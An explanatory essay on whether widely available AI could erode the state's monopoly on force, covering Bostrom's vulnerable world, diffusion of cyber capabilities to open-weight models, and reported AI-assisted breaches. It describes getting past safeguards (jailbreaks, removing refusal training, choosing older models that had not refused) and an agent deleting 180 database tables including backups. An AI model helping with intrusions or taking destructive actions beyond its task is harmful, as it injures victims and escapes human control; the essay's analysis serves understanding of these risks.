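# Could Widely Available AI Produce a Decentralised, Free-for-All Security Environment?

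## What would a free-for-all be, and what prevents one now?

A free-for-all is a condition in which many independent actors can seriously harm one another and no authority can reliably prevent or punish it. The actors may be individuals, gangs, companies or small political groups. Some writers fear that powerful artificial intelligence (AI), if it becomes cheap and available to anyone, could bring this about by letting a person working alone do damage that once took an army or a large laboratory. The best-known statement of this fear, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers any invention that would let almost anyone cause mass destruction, not just AI. It concludes that policing as it now exists could not cope.

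### Three conditions

A free-for-all requires that many actors can do serious harm, that potential victims often can neither block nor deter attacks, and that no authority can enforce rules on everyone.

Familiar dangers usually meet only part of this description. Almost any adult with a car could drive it into a crowd, and barriers protect only a few streets, but very few people try it and the police nearly always catch those who do. No world police force restrains the states that have nuclear weapons, but there are only nine such states, and each has reason to fear retaliation. A free-for-all is also a matter of degree, and it can exist in one area of life without the others. Software, for example, could be a free-for-all while the streets stay orderly.

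War between states differs from a free-for-all because its parties are few, can be located and can sign a truce. A small group seizing power is also a different problem, because it involves too much authority rather than too little. AI systems acting against everyone, including the people who run them, would be different too, since in a free-for-all the systems do what their users ask. Samuel Martin makes similar distinctions in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*. He puts the spread of cheap weapons that favour weak attackers under "decay", a heading for scenarios in which society grows more fragile without one decisive war or takeover. War and totalitarianism have their own headings, and he leaves out takeover by AI systems. He rates decay as highly plausible but, except for the spread of dangerous weapons, of moderate or low severity. He acknowledges that these ratings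 rest on intuition.

The distinctions matter because a remedy for one danger can worsen another. Martin gives the example of surveillance that a government needs against rogue attackers but that later expands beyond that purpose.

### What limits private violence

The ability to kill has always been widespread. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. His remedy was a ruler strong enough to protect everybody, to whom people give up part of their freedom. In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state in similar terms, as a community that successfully claims the "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Anyone else, such as a security guard, may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber called a society with no institution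 that uses force "anarchy". A free-for-all need not go that far, because governments, courts and police could all survive and still claim the monopoly, but often fail to enforce it.

The state usually acts after a crime. It cannot post an officer beside every citizen, so the rarity of very destructive private attacks must also have other causes.

One barrier to a free-for-all is the cost and skill that powerful weapons require. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, pointed out in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. Money alone is not enough. For example, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, was rich and sought biological weapons, but failed to make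 one that worked.

A large plot also needs accomplices, any of whom may lose their nerve, boast or go to the police. The risk of being caught restrains people with something to lose, but does little to restrain someone who expects to die in the attack.

Finally, few people want to do great harm. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to such an undeterrable group, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion. Nobody has measured this figure, but the argument holds even if it is quite wrong. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a mass killing if he could. If people's motives stay the same, the expected number of attackers is 0.001 when a thousand people have the means and 100 when a hundred million do.

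That multiplication treats ability and willingness as unrelated, which they may not be. Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people with home-made bombs over 17 years; Joy remarked that it was lucky he had not been a molecular biologist. If years of training in biology tend to weed out violent people, or at least bring them under the eyes of colleagues, the true number of capable attackers today lies below the simple product. A machine that supplied the skill without the training would remove that filter. (The calculation also leaves out how attackers and defenders respond to each other, which formal models of conflict try to capture.)

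Of these limits, the need for skill is the one AI would weaken most. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Yoshua Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is much weaker than showing that the models would help, and advice cannot replace materials such as enriched uranium. But where an attack consists entirely of information, as an attack on a computer does, skill is most of what the attacker needs.

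AI can also reduce a criminal's need for accomplices, who might talk. It can write programs, translate threats and plan a schedule, at least where its developer has not trained it to refuse. It could raise or lower the risk of capture, since it can help criminals hide and help investigators search records. AI gives hardly anyone a wish to kill a million people, though Martin's scenarios include persuasion tools that make recruits easier to find. But the wish for money is common, so a free-for-all made up of many moderate harms, such as theft and extortion, would draw on a far larger pool of willing people than Bostrom's one in a million.

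These other limits largely determine whether the state's monopoly itself would weaken, although the economist Samuel Hammond argues that AI could also undermine governments more directly.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, he hypothesises that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's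 population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a crime that over 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate where their vital security interests are at stake.
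- Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom's main illustration, "easy nukes", begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb that uses it turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks the reader to suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

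Szilard could try to keep the secret, but to persuade colleagues to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the knowledge. A government could ban nuclear research, but the physicists it shut out would try to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the method independently. Confiscating the ingredients would work no better, since glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Sooner or later some people would use the method out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for ransom. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and the authorities execute anyone who holds forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse. The world avoided this because nuclear bombs happened to be hard to make, not because any treaty or police force prevented it.

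Bostrom argues that the more destructive a weapon is, the less easy it has to be to make before it threatens civilisation. If a five-person, semi-skilled team needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could, in the same year, make a disease that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. He also describes other kinds of vulnerability, such as weapons that reward a state for striking first. He mentions in passing an invention that makes criminal enterprises much easier to expand, which is closer to everyday disorder than a lone bomber is.

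He considers four responses. Stopping technological development everywhere is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones could gain time. Changing people's motives would probably achieve little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from this sort of technology by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and the plausible answers span several powers of ten. Halving a number moves it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5 to 10 per cent of a range three to six powers wide.

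That leaves preventive policing and global governance. The police would have to stop these people during preparation, because they accept punishment and so cannot be deterred. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck device with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes suspicious scenes to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send police. He calculates that the system would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Governments would have to build it in advance, because the warning might come only hours or days before the first attack. They would also need governance above the state, because a single state that refused to take part could shelter the attacker.

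Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority crush unusual ways of life, and that a bad world government might never face a rival that showed a better way. He does not say whether the protection would be worth these risks. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is more sceptical. He doubts that technology is moving the world towards anything like easy nukes, and he warns against relying too heavily on governance.

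Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment assumes an attack that defenders can only prevent, because nothing stops a nuclear explosion once it starts. He accepts that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. If AI mostly helps people attack things that their owners can repair or shield, the case for his drastic remedies is much weaker, though a free-for-all could still develop with far less devastation than his threshold requires.

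### Earlier versions of the idea

Parts of the argument had been in print for two decades. In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), James Dale Davidson, an American investment writer, and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times*, tied political order to the size a group must reach before it can use force effectively. They claimed that microprocessors were reducing that size. They predicted that large states would lose their advantage, violence would become more random and local, and organised crime would grow. They still welcomed much of the change, because talented people could escape taxation by working online. They also forecast that governments' capacity to tax would fall by 50 to 70 per cent and that the nation state would not survive. Tax capacity in rich countries has not fallen by anywhere near that much. The book drew little attention at first but later gained a cult following,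 according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The march of the sovereign individuals*. The economist Glen Weyl, who reviewed the book with hostility in *Sovereign Nonsense* (2022), still found it exceptionally influential in the technology world.

Joy's essay three years later was much darker. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of individuals, because knowledge alone would be enough to use them. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication added to the danger because an organism or a small robot can copy itself, while a bomb explodes only once. The claim that knowledge is enough fits software well, but it is less certain for biology, where an attacker must also handle living material.

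*The Future of Violence* (Wittes and Blum, 2015) warned that governments unable to protect people from harm will lose their legitimacy. This follows from Hobbes's bargain, in which people obey the state in return for protection. But the book also described "many-to-many threats and defenses". If governments are no longer solely responsible for security, we need to consider who else is defending as well as how widely the ability to attack has spread.

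### Terms from AI and software security

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, which sets millions or billions of numbers called parameters. Bengio and colleagues use "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. A *closed model* runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises. An *AI agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

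*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from the few who first have it to many others. If a frontier model can first do a task in January and a model that anyone can obtain can do it in October, the *diffusion lag* is nine months.

A hypothetical candle shop can illustrate three terms from software security. Its website runs on software that thousands of other shops also use. A customer notices that the web address of her receipt ends in her order number, 1041. She changes it to 1042 and sees a stranger's name and home address, because the software never checks whether the person requesting a receipt placed the order. That missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should forbid. A short program that requests every receipt in turn and saves the addresses is an *exploit*, a working method of using the flaw. The *patch* is the few lines of code that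 add the check.

Suppose the software's maker publishes the patch and the candle shop installs it three weeks later. Those three weeks are the *patch gap*, and they are dangerous because anyone can compare the old version with the new one and see where the flaw was. A flaw that attackers use before a fix exists is called a *zero-day*.

The *offence-defence balance* compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. Writing the receipt program and installing the patch each take an afternoon, but one program works against every shop that has not yet installed the patch. The shopkeeper may therefore pay a *private protector*, a company or association that supplies security to others, to block any visitor who asks for a thousand receipts in a minute. Shops might also delete addresses after delivery, which would leave a thief little to take. Such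 changes, which reduce the harm a capability does once people have it, are called *adaptation*.

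## How do the most advanced AI capabilities reach ordinary people?

A new AI capability usually appears first in a closed model that a large company has trained at great expense. Other people can get it when training becomes cheap enough for a smaller developer to repeat, when someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, or when they misuse, steal or copy the closed model. Free software that turns a model into an agent then makes the capability usable by people who could have done little with the model alone.

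### Cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the effect of falling training costs with a small formal model. A developer spends *i* dollars on computing power, or compute. The hardware of the day turns this money into a number of operations, *b* = *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*), and the training algorithm turns the operations into performance, *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*b*). Combining the two gives

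*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)) = *f*<sub>c</sub>(*i*),

where *f*<sub>c</sub> is what they call compute efficiency. Performance here means a direct measurement, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Capabilities, such as being able to write an exploit, depend on performance but can appear abruptly as it rises. Because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, the same *i* buys a higher *p* each year.

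The computation that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms also reduced the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition, which halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends would cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 each year. Actual prices fell at a similar rate. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard set of images cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021.

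Suppose a capability takes $100 million of compute today and the cost falls fourfold each year. After three years it costs about $1.6 million, and after five years about $100,000, which a small company could pay. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. But a company that still spends $100 million after five years gets a model that would have cost about $100 billion at the start. This *performance effect* explains why the biggest spenders keep reaching new capabilities first even as old ones spread.

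The leaders have also raised their spending. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about 4.6 million dollars in 2020, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to 100 million in 2023. Leaders increasingly keep their algorithmic discoveries secret too. Followers catch up mainly where better performance stops being useful. For instance, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so more spending on that task would bring little benefit. Developers of small specialised models can also lead without spending the most. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, so a dangerous biological tool could come from a fairly modest laboratory.

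The cost of training a model to a given capability falls fourfold a year, so a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget would follow about 20 months behind, and one with a thousandth about five years behind. Testers have measured much shorter lags, often around four months. Cheaper training alone would produce a four-month lag only if the follower spent nearly two-thirds as much as the leader. The public gets advanced capabilities long before it could afford to train models that have them, largely because some well-funded developers give their models away.

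### When a lead protects other people

During the lag, the leading developers can supply defenders with better tools than attackers have. Pilz and colleagues' main example is software, where a strong model can find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. OpenAI applies the same reasoning in its Daybreak programme, which gives approved defenders two tiers of access to its cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that the time available is shrinking. Even when attackers have an equally good model, a large company can run more copies and run them faster.

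The lead helps only if defenders can turn the extra time into lasting protection. A patch protects no one until it is installed, so the candle shop with a three-week patch gap gains little from a flaw's early discovery. In some fields, a better model may not help enough. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein predictor could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. A developer may also fail to notice a dangerous capability until the model is on sale, in which case defenders and attackers get it on the same day.

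### Published weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights deliberately gives up the lead. It can no longer monitor what people ask, filter their requests, ban them or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Users gain a good deal, since they can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on it not to change without notice.

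Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one safeguard that remains when its weights are released, because the training changes the weights themselves. Further training can undo it, usually without much loss of ability, because refusing is a small part of what the model has learned. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers made a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that refused less but still did most normal tasks.

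Attackers often don't need to alter an open-weight model before using it. The security research firm Irregular gave the unmodified GLM-5.3 a series of simulated attacks to carry out, and it refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safety controls. Such a delay gives defenders a little more time, but anyone with the weights can remove whatever refusals the developer adds.

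### Misuse, theft and imitation of closed models

People also try to misuse closed models. They may disguise the purpose of a request, or word it so that the model does not detect that it is harmful, which is known as jailbreaking. Security requests are hard to judge because a defender who wants to prove a flaw is real and an attacker who wants to exploit it may ask for the same program.

The safeguards do stop some requests. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a test of finding and patching bugs, counts a refusal as a failure. Refusals probably explain why GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, scored 41 per cent in November 2026 while the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna scored 76 per cent. The same refusals would hinder a legitimate engineer trying to fix the bugs.

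Criminals can avoid having an account in their own name by stealing someone else's. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, dealt with several cases in 2026 in which attackers broke into companies' cloud accounts and used up their AI allowances, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). Fraudulent charges sometimes passed 100,000 dollars in a day, and in the worst cases they reached a million before anyone stopped them. Underground shops that Google calls "LLM Mixers" then resell the access for between 0.10 and 25 dollars per million tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and providers usually charge by the token.)

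AISI's longest tests allow a model 100 million tokens. At the resellers' rates, that many tokens would cost between 10 and 2,500 dollars. AISI estimates that such a run costs about 85 dollars at list prices with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Stolen access is therefore not always cheaper, and some buyers are probably paying for anonymity or for a jailbroken model. Stolen access is also unreliable, because the victim or the provider can cut it off.

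Stealing the weights themselves would be far more serious, since the thief could then run and alter the model without the developer's knowledge. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A state that stole the weights would have good reason to keep them to itself, so a rival government might gain the model's capabilities well before the public did.

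A developer can imitate a stronger model without breaking into its maker's systems. In a method called distillation, the developer collects the stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on them, which saves some of the work that the stronger model's maker paid for. Researchers at Graphistry, a data-analysis company, suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) presents the claim as unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to the outlet.

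A model distilled from another, meaning trained on its outputs, may come to outperform it on some tasks. Some people have alleged that Z.ai distilled an earlier model, GLM-5.1, from Claude Opus 4.6. Dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a post on a practitioner's blog, reports that GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on the blog's own set of ten hacking exercises. If the allegation is true, the distilled model overtook its source on these exercises. Otherwise, Z.ai reached that level by itself, and keeping Opus's weights secret made no difference.

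### Free attack software

To work as an agent, a model needs software that passes its commands to other tools and returns the results. Security professionals have written such software for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. Criminals have downloaded several of these frameworks, which are free.

In November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about one of them, ARTEX, which criminals had used since at least August against organisations in finance, government, technology and other sectors. The bureau says it lets people with little technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that Google has confirmed attacks on live targets with two similar frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI. Google's analysts say these tools currently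 "trade stealth for velocity". They leave traces that defenders can spot, and the models behind them sometimes invent details.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested how far 18 models could get through a real intrusion without help, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached the end. When the firm gave attack software to the model it had ranked fifteenth, that model matched the top-ranked one, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. This is a single test by a company that sells security services, but it suggests that a publicly available model can become more dangerous after its release when someone improves the software around it.

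### How long is the lag?

Testers measure the diffusion lag by giving open and closed models the same tasks. They then match each open model to the closed model with the most similar performance and count the months between the two release dates.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measures the lag for the research organisation Epoch AI, using its Capabilities Index, which combines measurements of model capability into a single scale. AISI tested only cyber skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests both general capability and cyber skills. It assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek (CAISI, 2026), and later GLM-5.2.

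| Measured by | Open-weight model | Type of task | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Leading models since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |

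AISI's 70 short tasks range from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need a security expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The long attacks take place in simulated networks. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few networks.

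The lag on cyber tasks has shortened from the 6 to 10 months that AISI found in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag in general capability may not have shortened, since Edwards and Emberson put it at four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025.

These figures could be misleading for several reasons. Developers may tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate the gap, because testers may run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can be worse than the original. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get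 the best out of them. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of exploit writing, the best American models gained full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 did so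 in none.

GLM-5.3 came out the next month and closed much of this gap, nearly matching Mythos Preview on one exploit-writing benchmark. CAISI's parent agency estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In Irregular's tests, however, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, whereas GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios.

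In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals compared an open model with one that OpenAI supplies only to approved users. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which draws on a WIRED article, describes two simulated corporate settings. In one, the models had to get into a company's network through its public website. In the harder one, they had to break into one company to reach another.

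The restricted Daybreak version of GPT-6 Sol achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent. In the harder setting, GPT-6 Sol scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek scored 21. The Geek describes the overall figures as averages over the two settings, which implies that DeepSeek did slightly better in the easier one (about 78 per cent against 75). An attempt cost 2 to 3 dollars with DeepSeek and 17 to 46 dollars with GPT-6 Sol.

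The comparison covers only two simulated settings, so it is weak evidence. OpenAI had also announced a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, that month, and Alex Zenla of the security company Edera warned that American laboratories may have stronger systems they have not released. But the comparison weakens the case for relying on restricted access to keep this level of skill from the public.

### What happens to the price

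Once a model exists, the price of running it also tends to fall, as competitors offer the same performance for less. If the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold each year, a task that costs 1,000 dollars today would cost 100 to 200 dollars after one year and 10 to 40 dollars after two.

Some comparisons show an even steeper fall. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI's cost per task was $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, a 45-fold difference. The costs for GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of only two and a half. AISI based these figures on advertised prices, and tasks that both models always solve are likely to be the easier ones.

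A lower price per token does not always make a model cheaper to use, because some models use far more tokens for the same task. On CyberBench, Claude Haiku 5.5 cost about a sixth as much per token as GPT-6 Sol but used more than five times as many tokens, so the two cost nearly the same per test ($1.25 and $1.34). Newer models and open models are not always cheaper either. Grok 4.7 cost $8.54 per test, almost three times as much as Grok 4.5, and scored slightly lower. GLM-5.3, an open model, cost twice as much as GPT-6 Sol and scored lower.

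Failed attempts raise the cost of a completed attack. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. At the same price per attempt, a completed attack would cost about six times as much with K3 as with the best closed models.

Buyers can ignore the expensive models, however. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75 per cent on CyberBench at five cents per test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli firm A Security found a similar spread in cost with its own attack software. Each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and between $9.54 and $31.85 with closed models, although these figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan. The price of the cheapest adequate model therefore matters more to diffusion than the average price does, and almost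 anyone can afford a few dollars per attempt.

### What still limits diffusion

The largest open models do not fit on a home computer. GLM-5.2, for example, has 744 billion parameters, according to Sivesind (2026) in *Alert*. Storing them at one byte each would take 744 gigabytes of fast memory, and running the model would take more. A good home graphics card has a few tens of gigabytes. Most people would have to rent machines or pay a hosting company, which could keep records or refuse their business.

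Smaller models lower this barrier. Qwen 3.8 27B needs about 27 gigabytes by the same estimate, and it scored 68 per cent on CyberBench, ten points below GPT-6 Sol. Its maker, Alibaba, has usually published the weights of models this size.

Running costs limit how many attacks someone can attempt more than they limit any single attempt. At the prices in the Vals test, attempting one attack on each of a thousand companies would cost $2,000 to $3,000 with DeepSeek and $17,000 to $46,000 with GPT-6 Sol. A criminal gang could easily pay the lower sum, but a teenager probably could not.

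Attackers still need some skill, although frameworks such as ARTEX reduce how much. They must choose a target, notice when the model is wrong and use what it steals. In GuidePoint Security's *China's new open source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Jason Baker, a consultant at the firm, says many of the AI-made exploits researchers were finding in June 2026 were not very good. When the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws that October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online.

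Test scores also overstate what a model would achieve in a real operation. In "The Last Ones", the model has four advantages that a real attacker lacks: it starts with access to the network, a route to the goal certainly exists, nobody is defending the machines, and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

Memory can inflate scores too. In one test, Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model drew on its memory of the original code. This memory sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. An attacker looking for an undiscovered flaw has no clean version of the code to compare against, so success in this test is weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

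## What have individuals already done with AI?

Individuals and small groups have used AI to break into government agencies, universities, emergency services and online shops, and have stolen very large numbers of personal and financial records. In the best-documented cases, AI agents did much of the technical work while a person gave short instructions. The harm has been theft and lost data, far below the devastation Bostrom had in mind. Nearly all the evidence comes from security companies, and it shows more clearly how much the attackers automated than how much skill AI gave them.

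### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an intruder broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The security company Gambit Security described the breach in February but waited until 10 April to publish its full technical report so that the victims had time to respond, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

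The intruder sent Claude Code more than 1,000 prompts, asking it to analyse weaknesses, write attack scripts and draft reports, and used GPT-4.1 to help analyse the stolen data, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools*. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'* reports that the AI wrote and ran about 75 per cent of the commands sent to the victims' machines. The intruder also did some of the hacking by hand, and combining manual work with AI made the intrusion much faster, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026).

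According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle registrations. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the first figure cannot be a count of residents. The intruder also took control of hundreds of internal systems. The cost of the operation is unknown.

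Accounts differ on who did it. VPNCentral and TechRadar describe a single attacker, while Live Science describes a small group. The disagreement may come from the phrase "single threat actor", since security companies use "threat actor" for both groups and individuals. ThaiCERT counts at least ten victims rather than nine, but its total includes a financial institution. Gambit based its account on forensic material it recovered from the operation. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* is more guarded, as its title shows, but repeats Gambit's finding that the hacker exploited at least 20 security flaws.

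### Card theft from online shops

Gambit also reported a campaign against online shops, which left a much fuller record. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reconstructs the campaign from a server the attacker used to prepare the attacks. The campaign began by July 2026 and was still running when Gambit published its findings on 22 September. Between 10 and 15 September, the attacker launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees.

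The operator, who wrote in Chinese, used three free agent programs. One searched websites for flaws and another tried to break in. The third, Hermes, coordinated the campaign and carried out direct orders. The first two ran on Chinese open-weight models. Hermes used Claude Opus 4.6, because newer models had refused its requests. The operator typed 1,951 prompts to Hermes over 260 sessions, or only a few per target. Many were very short. In one, the operator asked whether a report contained "anything worth doing".

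The operator obtained the details of more than 600,000 unexpired payment cards from two companies. The agents also planted skimmers, code that copies card details as customers type them into a payment page. @IT's *ECサイトを侵害してカード情報60万件超が流出 複数のAIエージェントが役割分担* reports that the operator ordered skimmers planted at 27 companies and that Gambit confirmed them at 19. Origo's *AI-támadás* (2026) gives at least 119 infected websites. Part of the difference may be that one company can run several websites.

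Some of the damage was probably accidental. At a bicycle retailer, an agent tried to delete the working tables it had created in the shop's database, but its instructions were too broad. It erased 180 tables, including backups made by the shop's administrator, according to @IT.

The operation cost less than a team of hackers would charge, but more than press reports suggest. Таралеж's *Хакер използва AI, за да проникне в десетки организации за пет дни*, which relays a Forbes article, gives the cost as about $8,000. Sela found that the operator had spent $7,005.71 on AI models in the four weeks to 25 August, then made about twice as many model calls a day for another three weeks. He estimates the total at $12,000 to $18,000.

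The $25 per company is the average cost of 101 scans, which only search for weaknesses. Sela's totals imply that the operator spent about $240 to $520 a day in the last three weeks, or about $1,400 to $3,100 over the six days from 10 to 15 September. Dividing that by 27 compromised companies gives a rough estimate of $50 to $120 per successful breach. This covers only the AI models, not the servers or the operator's time.

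Gambit has not identified the operator, and nobody has established whether anyone used the stolen cards. Cloudflare, an internet company whose services the operator used, began shutting down the servers involved, but new ones soon replaced them, according to Таралеж.

### The twelve agents of BOSSAI

The security company Acronis discovered a third operation, which it calls BOSSAI, through a misconfigured server. The server held more than 90,000 files, including chat histories, attack tools and victims' data. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that one operator, whom Acronis believes to be Taiwanese, used twelve agents to target hundreds of organisations in eleven countries.

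Different agents wrote code, scanned websites and carried out attacks. They did not pass work to one another, so the operator had to coordinate them. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that the operator could assign tasks and follow the agents' progress through the messaging apps WeChat and LINE. Saved instructions carried methods and details about targets from one campaign to the next. Several tools could act without approval.

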